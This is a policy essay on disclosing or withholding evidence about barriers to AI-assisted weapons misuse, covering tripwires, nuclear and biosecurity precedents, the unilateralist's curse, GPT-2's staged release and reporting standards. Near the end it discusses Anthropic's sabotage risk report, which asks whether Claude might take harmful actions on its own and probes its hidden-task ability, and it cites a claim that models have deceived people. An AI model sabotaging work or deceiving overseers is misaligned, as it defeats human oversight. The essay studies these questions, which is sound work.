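The if-then commitments in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer can appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. People who expect such models next year think the commitments will force strong safeguards soon, while people who think dangerous models will never arrive expect the commitments to require only some testing. Both groups can also forecast the same event if the threshold is clear enough for them to agree on whether a model has crossed it.

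Karnofsky's example shows how specific a clear threshold might need to be. He suggests a malicious actor with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Forecasters can disagree more usefully about whether a model meets that test than about whether it provides "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from an early OpenAI framework.

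Karnofsky's second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), considers which thresholds companies should choose. It uses "tripwire" for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. A good tripwire needs a plausible account of how harm would occur. The potential damage must be very large, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must be hard to put in place, since otherwise the developer could adopt them now. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be specific enough for researchers to design a test around it.

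Karnofsky proposes six candidate tripwires. One is the ability to guide a non-expert through making a basic chemical or biological weapon, and another is the ability to help a moderately resourced state develop much worse ones. Two concern computer attacks, one covers much cheaper persuasion, and the last is the automation of AI research itself. He acknowledges that the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. Company frameworks of the time listed thresholds with little explanation of how they were chosen, so readers had no similar reasoning to dispute. Karnofsky therefore wants extensive public analysis of the threats behind the thresholds, as well as publication of the thresholds themselves. He wants input from both specialists and ordinary citizens, since deciding which risks justify burdensome precautions is partly a matter of values.

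Karnofsky also wants developers to describe the hardest test they could in principle run, which he calls a limit eval. For the first tripwire, this might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Few developers would run such a test often, but describing it helps them interpret the results of quicker tests. If a quicker test is strictly easier than the limit eval, a model that fails it would also fail the limit eval, though passing it doesn't show that the model would pass the limit eval. Once a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability.

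A sceptic can reply that people readily agree on conditions that are far away, but stop agreeing once they would have to act on them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment that a careful person might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model deceives people or pretends to share their aims. The post contends that models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, and development has continued. The example is a little unfair, since nobody signed that commitment in 2020, and a person who had might have defined deception more narrowly. But it fits what happened to the real commitments. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of its defenders says that the original plan depended on governments turning company policies into regulation, and that this has become extremely unlikely. Karnofsky had allowed for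 part of this problem in his 2024 primer, where he warned that voluntary promises alone would not hold companies back for long and suggested an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was about to overtake it.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have published information about technical barriers to mass destruction before. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth argued in the report that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and can't fulfill that responsibility if they are ignorant. Because he didn't expect most citizens to follow the physics, he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could then explain the bomb to everyone else.

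Military security prevented the *Smyth Report* from giving a full account, as General Leslie Groves acknowledges in the foreword, which appears on the Nuclear Museum's page for the report. The government sold the report for 35 cents, and its readers included people Smyth had not addressed. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, calls it "must reading" for anyone keenly interested in the bomb, including foreign nationals.

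In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) came closer to a list of thresholds. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, turning it into fissile material, or making that material into a weapon. They wanted an international authority to own and run everything in those categories. Nations could keep the rest, such as radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors.

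The plan depended on uranium being indispensable and rich deposits occurring in relatively few places. If only the authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a "red light", and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the miners intended. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to detect an operation that shouldn't exist than the misuse of a lawful one. They estimated that a single enrichment plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors, and doubted that even this would be enough.

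Governments never created the authority. The nuclear safeguards they later adopted track fissile material but leave it in national hands under inspection, an arrangement close to the one that Barnard and colleagues had rejected as inadequate. Openness about the barrier helped governments and the public see what needed controlling, but it didn't produce agreement on who should control it, so the precedent supports a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from it.

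Barnard and colleagues also described the case in which their plan would fail. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult. Biological misuse looks closer to that case, because the scarce ingredient is expertise rather than material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and lock it up, and satellites can photograph mines, but nobody can take an inventory of who knows how to do something, and a satellite can't detect a person learning a skill from an AI model.

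Whether a barrier is a lack of materials or a lack of knowledge affects the risk of disclosure as well as the means of control. Dean Acheson's committee, which forwarded the 1946 report to the Secretary of State, estimated that the first round of disclosures might save as much as one year for a well-equipped country able to build a bomb within five years. The committee doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could move so fast, and thought that a slower programme would gain nothing appreciable. America could explain the barrier at little risk because a reader who understood it perfectly still had no uranium, enrichment plant or bomb factory. When the barrier is a lack of knowledge, explaining it can begin to remove it.

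The analogy holds better for the physical parts of the problem. Karnofsky notes that restrictions on key materials and services, such as DNA synthesis, might keep weapons out of reach even of people with expert advice. A supplier can check orders, and publishing that it does so reveals little. Training the largest models also requires a great many chips, which governments can count. A trained model is harder to control because a thief needs only a copy.

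### Putting people off

If skill is the main barrier to misuse, an accurate account of it may discourage would-be attackers. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the weapons proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, explains why biological weapons programmes have struggled. It compares the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Money, equipment and written instructions did not guarantee success. The work also needed experienced people who stayed together, shared what they learned and had competent managers. Secrecy made this harder, because people who must hide their work from outsiders, and often from each other, have trouble learning from mistakes.

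She wrote mainly for people who assess threats. Analysts who count equipment and published papers will overrate a programme that has plenty of both but can't make them work together, and governments may then focus on the wrong obstacles. The same reasoning applies to public warnings about AI, because a warning that a model will soon let non-experts make biological weapons could make this sound easy. If that impression is false, a truthful description of the barriers might prevent an attempt by someone who believes it.

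Whether publishing the barriers reduces the total danger depends on how many people it deters and how much it raises the others' chance of success. Suppose 100 people would each attempt misuse with a 2% chance of success, which gives two expected successes. If publishing deters half of them and raises the chance for the rest to 3%, the expected number falls to 1.5. If it deters only ten, the expected number rises to 2.7. In general, deterring a fraction d of the attempts reduces the danger only if the chance of success among the rest rises by a factor of less than 1/(1 − d). For d = 10%, this is a relative increase of less than about 11%.

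Even this overstates the benefit of publication, because the people who give up may be the ones who would have failed anyway. Publication mostly discourages harmless amateurs, who learn that they need years of practice. The information is mostly useful to more dangerous people, such as trained biologists, who learn which part of the work to practise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases show that the work was hard, but not that anyone abandoned it after reading how hard it was. A general account of management failures also carries much less risk than a current list of the steps at which people using AI get stuck.

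Discouragement also works only while the barriers hold, a problem the other four arguments don't have. A laboratory that reports every year that beginners still fail will one day have to report that they succeed or say nothing, and regular readers would notice the silence. This can happen quickly, as newer models already avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants in the 2025 trial. Anyone who publishes barriers to discourage attackers should decide beforehand what to publish when a barrier falls.

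## The case for withholding

Advocates of withholding would keep the barriers private from the start, so that nobody has to decide what to announce when one is overcome. They would still tell the people who need to know. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a guide to risky information in biology, write that telling one key researcher about an idea sometimes brings almost all the benefit of sharing it and avoids most of the risk.

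The case rests on four mechanisms: warnings draw attackers' attention to a weapon, a description of the last barrier directs their effort, harmless facts add up to a dangerous whole, and publication can't be undone. Most of the detailed thinking about these mechanisms comes from biology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that security rules designed for dangerous materials work poorly for dangerous information.

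### Attention

A public warning can help an attacker even if it contains no technical details. The attacker learns that an option exists, that well-informed people fear it, and often that they feel unprepared for it.

Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. An AI company might send a similar signal by announcing that it has added safeguards because its new model could help with one particular kind of weapon.

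A demonstration attracts more attention than an argument, so *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people to take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard when demonstrating a weakness they have found.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The main evidence that attention hazards matter for weapons of mass destruction is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it. Al-Zawahiri was passing on what he had learned from a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda's leaders "only became aware of them" because their enemy kept saying in public how worried it was that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could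 get. The following month he and Atif started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the message after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. He had bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of a biological agent, spread over Washington, would kill half the city.

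The message deserves some weight, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the claim. But George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's weapons work to a longstanding ambition of its leaders, and bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. The structure that al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, so it is hard to take "only became aware" literally. Perhaps the leaders already wanted such weapons and turned to biology because of the warnings. That would still be a serious effect, but Lewis and colleagues make the stronger claim that American concern prompted the biological programme.

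By his own account, al-Zawahiri became interested in the weapons because of the claim that they were easy to make. But his programme went badly. He dismissed his first scientist in 2000 for poor results, and the second had to abandon his laboratory when the invasion began. A truthful account of the barriers might have put al-Zawahiri off. The memo is therefore better evidence against alarming warnings, especially exaggerated ones, than against publishing barriers.

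One memo also can't show how often warnings have this effect. Groups that heard Cohen and did nothing would have had no reason to write about it, and the records of groups that acted on what they heard would rarely reach a journalist.

### Direction

An attacker who has chosen a goal can use a published barrier to decide where to spend his effort. The hypothetical novice in an earlier section had a 1.5% chance of completing a five-stage project, mostly because his chance of passing the third stage was only 5%. If he has time to learn one stage well enough to be certain of passing it, and picks that stage at random, his chance of completing the project averages 7.7%. It is about four times as high, 30%, if he knows to pick the third.

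He could also discover the weak stage by failing at it. In that case, the disclosure saves him the time and money he would have spent on failed attempts, and the risk of being noticed. It helps him most when each attempt is slow or conspicuous.

Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that the most hazardous piece of information is the hardest to discover, and that it may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. They add that information is particularly dangerous when it can substitute for something an attacker lacks.

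A careless AI developer can use the same disclosure without bad intent. If a trial finds that models are poor at diagnosing failed experiments, a company that wants to sell a better laboratory assistant learns what to work on. If it then releases the model's weights without testing for misuse, anyone, including an attacker, can use the improved model. Companies would probably work on diagnosis anyway, since ordinary biologists want help with it. This argument for withholding is stronger for barriers that matter a lot to attackers and little to anyone else, because companies have less reason to remove those on their own.

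### Accumulation

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still missing. If a project requires four facts, and an attacker has a 10% chance of working out each one on his own, his chance of getting all four is 0.01%. Publishing one of the facts raises that chance to 0.1%, publishing two raises it to 1%, three to 10%, and all four to 100%.

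Suppose someone attempting misuse has a 0.01% chance of success, and each of four papers multiplies that chance by ten. The first paper adds less than a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds 90 points, even if all four look equally dull. A reviewer who considers only the first paper will reasonably approve it, and can't know whether the other three will follow. A reviewer of the last paper may approve it because it resembles three papers that did no harm.

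A fact can also become more dangerous after it is published. Lewis and colleagues advise reviewers to consider where technology is heading, since a technique that is expensive today may soon be cheap. AI could have a similar effect by making scattered facts easier to find and combine.

It is hard to know how far to take this argument. Almost any fact in biology could contribute to harm when combined with others, and Lewis and colleagues say there is no clear line between dangerous information and the rest. A developer could reasonably check whether a planned disclosure would be dangerous in combination with what it has already published, but a rule against publishing anything that could contribute to harm would shut down most of the field.

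### Irreversibility

A group can't withdraw a finding after publishing it, so waiting is valuable when the group expects to learn more. For example, if publication has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30, publishing today has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. Suppose waiting a year would reveal whether publication would do good or harm, but would reduce the benefit to 7 units. The group would then publish only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 7, or 5.6.

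If nobody learns anything during the year, however, publishing at the end of it is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 30, or −0.4, because part of the benefit has been lost. Delay can also do permanent damage, for instance if an attack succeeds that better-informed defenders would have stopped. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty usually calls for caution because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They also say this makes information that clarifies the size of a hazard very valuable. A developer that withholds a finding therefore has reason to keep investigating it.

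### The unilateralist's curse

Withholding fails if one person who knows the secret decides to share it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is likely even when everyone means well. Imagine that ten groups have each found the same barrier, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. In general it is

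P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of groups and p is each one's chance of making the mistake. With five groups P is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

Wrongly withholding does much less damage than wrongly publishing. If publication would be beneficial and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding, the chance that all ten withhold is one in ten billion. The outcome is therefore biased towards publication even though no individual group is.

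Bostrom and colleagues mention the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

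The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which each group should be less willing to act alone. The groups could, for example, vote on whether to publish. With ten groups and a 10% error rate, the chance that a majority wrongly favours publishing is about one in 7,000. If the groups can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before it publishes. To reduce the chance that any of them wrongly publishes to 10%, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%.

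These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version, acknowledges in a note that real agents are likely to share information. If all ten groups rely on the same test, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance that anyone wrongly publishes is 10%. If they share a judgement half the time and judge separately otherwise, the chance is about 38%. AI developers probably make quite similar mistakes, since they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use many of the same tests.

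But correlation also makes voting less useful. If ten groups rely on the same test, they will all be wrong whenever it misleads them, so the vote fails 10% of the time instead of once in 7,000. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, similarly objects to majorities whose members all follow the same guru, because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately. Competition between companies is another shared influence and may raise every company's error rate at once.

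Bostrom and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists now have more freedom and more reason to act independently than in the past. Lewis and colleagues give one such reason, that universities seldom grant tenure for papers a scientist chose not to publish.

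### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent text, but withheld the three largest of its four versions. It feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate online abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the "staged release" that followed. The second-smallest version came out in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

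Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported within days of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some claimed that OpenAI's only reason for withholding the model was to generate publicity.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Later that month, in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* puts the computing cost at about $50,000. Gokaslan and Cohen argued that their release would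 help people detect machine-written text. The episode fits the unilateralist's curse quite well, since Leahy's restraint achieved little once another group decided to publish.

OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but other people could download an equivalent model after about six. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model, reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay helped, that the model was never very useful for abuse, or that OpenAI missed some of the misuse. Solaiman and colleagues say they could not easily monitor states and other skilled groups.

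They also concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller version. Critics of withholding can cite this conclusion, but an advocate could reply that OpenAI gave up most of its secrecy in February by publishing that description.

In their monitoring, Solaiman and colleagues also found people discussing misuse on public forums after the announcement, and attributed this to the media coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The announcement seems to have drawn the attention of people who couldn't do much with it. Today's models are far easier to use, so the same people might now get further.

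### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy that depends on the cost of replication weakens as that cost falls. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and says he can now train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost has fallen roughly 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, someone with $1,000 could have trained GPT-2 about four years after its release.

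Most people who want a capable model can download an open-weight one instead of training their own. The important delay is therefore the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and a freely available model matching it. During the lag, the closed model's developer can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and watch for misuse. Afterwards, people can run a model with the same ability without those controls.

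The lag between closed and open-weight models varies by task and changes with each release. Suppose it is nine months for a dangerous ability, and the defence takes 18 months to build. If defenders start when the closed model is released, its safeguards cover only half the time they need. If they first learn of the problem when the open-weight model is released, the safeguards cover none of it. A short lag therefore weakens the case for withholding a finding from everyone, but strengthens the case for telling defenders quickly and privately.

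Findings about barriers may stay secret for longer than findings about models. Anyone who has downloaded a model can test how good its answers are. To learn where beginners fail when they follow those answers, they would need a trial as slow and expensive as Active Site's, or many failed attempts. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a model's test scores, which outsiders will soon be able to reproduce, but withhold a detailed account of the barriers.

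### What secrecy costs

One objection to withholding is that it also keeps information from defenders. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of toxin and, with the journal's agreement, withheld its genetic sequence because nobody had an antitoxin for it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. The secrecy delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first appeared. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that it was less unusual than originally claimed and that existing antitoxins worked better against it.

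People can also stumble into a hazard that nobody warned them about. In 2001 an Australian team trying to control mouse numbers published its discovery that an altered virus killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise do something similar to a more dangerous virus without realising the risk. How far such benefits outweigh the help to attackers varies by field.

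Another objection is that companies can use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire, and Lewis and colleagues say the same of late ones. Secrecy therefore works best when it begins early and goes unnoticed, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a security measure from a cover-up. A company that says its evidence is too dangerous to publish may be right, but it would say the same if the evidence were merely weak or embarrassing.

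Secrecy may also be hard to undo. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 report, warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark was writing about government regulation, where he thinks "policy is a ratchet" and governments rarely give back power. If secrecy rules work the same way, withholding is harder to reverse than its advocates suppose.

The last objection is that capable attackers can find the barrier themselves. Lewis and colleagues accept this for a small number of sophisticated adversaries, who probably already know any easily discovered fact, so sharing it mainly helps defenders. This doesn't hold for a large number of unskilled adversaries, many of whom would never make even an easy discovery. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill. Withholding therefore mostly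 defends against amateurs, but AI could weaken that defence by making the discovery for them. A developer that leaves a barrier out of its report also has to make sure its model won't describe that barrier to anyone who asks.

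## The case for graded disclosure

A developer can also publish its conclusion with an outline of its method, and show the sensitive details only to people it has vetted. The public might learn how many people took a test and that most beginners failed it, while a few outside experts also learn where they failed. Those experts can then make an attestation, a public statement about whether the withheld evidence supports the published claim.

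A small group of reviewers can provide much of the benefit of publication at much less risk. Suppose a finding contains a mistake, and each reviewer who sees the full evidence has a 50% chance of noticing it and a 1% chance of leaking the details. If five reviewers work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one notices the mistake and a 5% chance that at least one leaks the details. With 200 readers, somebody will almost certainly notice the mistake, but the chance of a leak rises to 87%.

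The calculation overstates how well small groups catch mistakes, because reviewers from the same field may all overlook the same one. It also counts only the benefit of checking, but some findings are useful only if many people act on them. Only a handful of engineers need to know about a weakness in one company's safeguards, but a warning to hospitals has to reach thousands of people, and one of them will probably leak it. Advocates of graded disclosure therefore have to say who should receive which information, and why the public should believe what those people report.

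### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information from biological tests of AI models into three tiers. The brief reflects the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, an outline of the method, the participants' background, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the main results and the study's limitations |
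| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and techniques for improving a model's performance |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

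The Forum puts the outline of a study in the public tier because scientists need it to judge the results and it helps attackers little. A complete threat model describes who might attack, how they would do it and what AI would contribute. The Forum would show the full model only to trusted experts, who can debate whether it is realistic, and would keep most of it even from them if the potential harm were very large. Specific weaknesses stay private because an attacker could use them immediately. A developer can share them more widely after fixing them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

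For the safe adviser, this would roughly mean that everyone sees the success rates, trusted locksmiths learn about the second bolt, and only the manufacturer learns how people get past it.

Under the Forum's approach, information moves to a wider audience only when there is "high confidence" that this won't create an information or attention hazard. This standard is hard to meet because hardly anyone has measured how often such hazards lead to harm. A company that applied it strictly would keep a lot of harmless detail private too.

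The tiers are defaults, and eight of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list, including the main findings, may move to a different tier depending on the results. When a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. Researchers may decide to publish little more than the overall level of risk if a model has crossed a capability threshold.

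Readers should ask for more evidence when a company says its model is harmless than when it says its model is dangerous, because the company benefits from the first claim and usually has less to gain from the second. But once a model has crossed a threshold, the company will normally go on to claim that its safeguards are good enough for release. That claim is also reassuring and in the company's interest, so it needs more evidence too.

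The experts disagreed about what to publish on model enhancements, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Many wanted these to be public, since a low score means little if the testers hardly tried, but the same techniques could help someone misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing general facts, such as how many hours the testers spent, and keeping the techniques within trusted networks.

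It also advises keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within those networks. Yet the Active Site trial, which it later helped fund, published its results step by step with its advisory board's approval. Apparently, people who know a study well can disclose more than the general rule suggests.

### STREAM

The Forum's brief mostly covers what a developer can safely publish, while the STREAM reporting standard covers what a reader needs. McCaslin and colleagues proposed the standard, which has 28 criteria in six groups, and revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that hands-on trials would need further criteria.

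| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is |
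| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, and who they were |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A model report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance.

Few of these criteria require disclosing anything an attacker could use. A developer can state the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the uncertainty in the score without naming a pathogen, so it can't plausibly cite security as a reason to omit them. It can even publish part of a dangerous question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example with the pathogen and the procedure blacked out. Readers can still see how long and detailed a good answer would be, and that the question is of about average difficulty.

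Some of the criteria cover information that is more awkward for the company than dangerous for the public. Developers should report any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how long they had to interpret them before releasing the model. They should also predict how models will perform in the near future. Outsiders can check a prediction later and defenders get some notice, although a would-be attacker also learns how long to wait for a better assistant.

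Another criterion is whether the developer decided how to interpret the scores before running the test. In one of the invented examples, a developer has told an outside body in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score would call for more testing. If the model then scores 65%, the developer can't raise the cutoff to 70% without the outside body knowing.

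A developer loses no points for withholding a hazardous detail if its report states that it has shown that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides an attestation. This is stricter than a general assurance that experts have reviewed the tests, because readers can tell who has seen each omitted detail.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for reporting a useless test if the report gave readers enough detail to see that the test was useless. Similarly, an attestation that a reviewer has seen the hidden questions is worth much less than an attestation that the questions are good.

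Most of the evidence outsiders can interpret comes from tests of the kind STREAM covers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the rest, the companies had not published enough for outsiders to interpret the results. This problem is growing because models now do so well on written tests that developers have to rely more on hands-on trials and on experts probing the model. The Forum would restrict the detailed methods of both.

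In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed and two co-authors use STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that more people should be able to see how the tests work, because the science of testing AI models is young and experts from many fields could improve it.

### Two biology papers

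Graded disclosure needs someone to run it, as biologists learned during a dispute over the H5N1 bird flu virus. By 2011, a Dutch and an American laboratory had altered the virus so that it could spread between mammals. The American government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials were supposed to find a way to give those details to the scientists and health authorities who needed them.

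In March 2012 the advisers reversed their position, and both papers appeared in full within three months. By then the advisers had seen revised manuscripts and heard more about the benefits of the research. They also changed their position partly because no system existed for sharing the redacted details, so redaction would have meant withholding them from nearly everyone. Nobody could set up such a system while two finished papers were awaiting publication, because it would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified, including those in countries where the virus was already infecting birds and people.

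Publication went more smoothly for a paper by Wittmann and colleagues in *Science* in October 2025. They had found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss some harmful proteins redesigned by AI. They worked with the software's makers on fixes, and the suppliers had updated versions by the time the paper came out. The most sensitive data are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that vets people who request them.

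Wittmann and colleagues planned the disclosure better, but they also had an easier problem. They had found a flaw in defensive software, which companies can repair with an update. There was no comparable way to make people immune to a new flu virus. The people who needed to know about the flaw were also few and easy to identify, whereas flu surveillance involves laboratories and health ministries all over the world.

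Findings about AI can resemble either case. If testers discover a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can usually fix the problem before publishing, as Wittmann and colleagues did. If a trial reveals which laboratory skill still stops beginners, there is nothing to patch, and the information stays sensitive as long as the barrier lasts. An access system for such findings might have to keep vetting people for years.

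### Grading the data

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would grade the data that AI models learn from. Its Biosecurity Data Levels are modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, with tighter controls on the small part that would contribute most to dangerous abilities in a model.

Unlike restricting reports, restricting data can affect models whose developers never test for misuse or publish anything about it. Keeping the most sensitive data out of training is particularly useful for open-weight models, because a determined user can remove any safeguards on them. But restrictions can't recall data people have already downloaded, so they mostly help with data scientists have yet to produce.

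They also create an attention hazard. The strictest label marks data sets that experts consider especially useful for causing harm, so a thief could use it to choose what to steal. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar concern about AI developers' own training data, and would keep the specific data used to make a model better at biology private. It suggests that developers could announce that they have excluded a broad category, such as virology, which would tell the public about a precaution without pointing to a particular data set.

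### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic has given outsiders access to several unredacted safety documents, which provides some evidence of how attestation works in practice. Anthropic said it redacted its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against weapons misuse, because the internal version contained proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses.

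In a pilot later that year, Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR and an internal team read the unredacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It uses the same two grounds for redaction.

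METR also read the unredacted version of this report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also protected the company's operational security. It agreed that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm.

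By Anthropic's labels, four of the five redactions protected the company and one protected the public. The proportion might be different for a report on biological weapons, which would contain more information that an attacker could use. But a redaction in a safety report doesn't necessarily cover something dangerous.

The information Anthropic left out of the report may matter more than the passages it redacted. A redaction at least shows readers where something is missing. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers persuaded METR to drop an objection or treat it as less serious. Other answers revealed problems. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for anything that might encourage power-seeking. The report says the scan failed to run on a small minority of them, and METR's review gives the figure as 4%. Anthropic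 also told METR that some experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological issues. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these details in the report.

### When the evidence doesn't support the conclusion

METR was more critical of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

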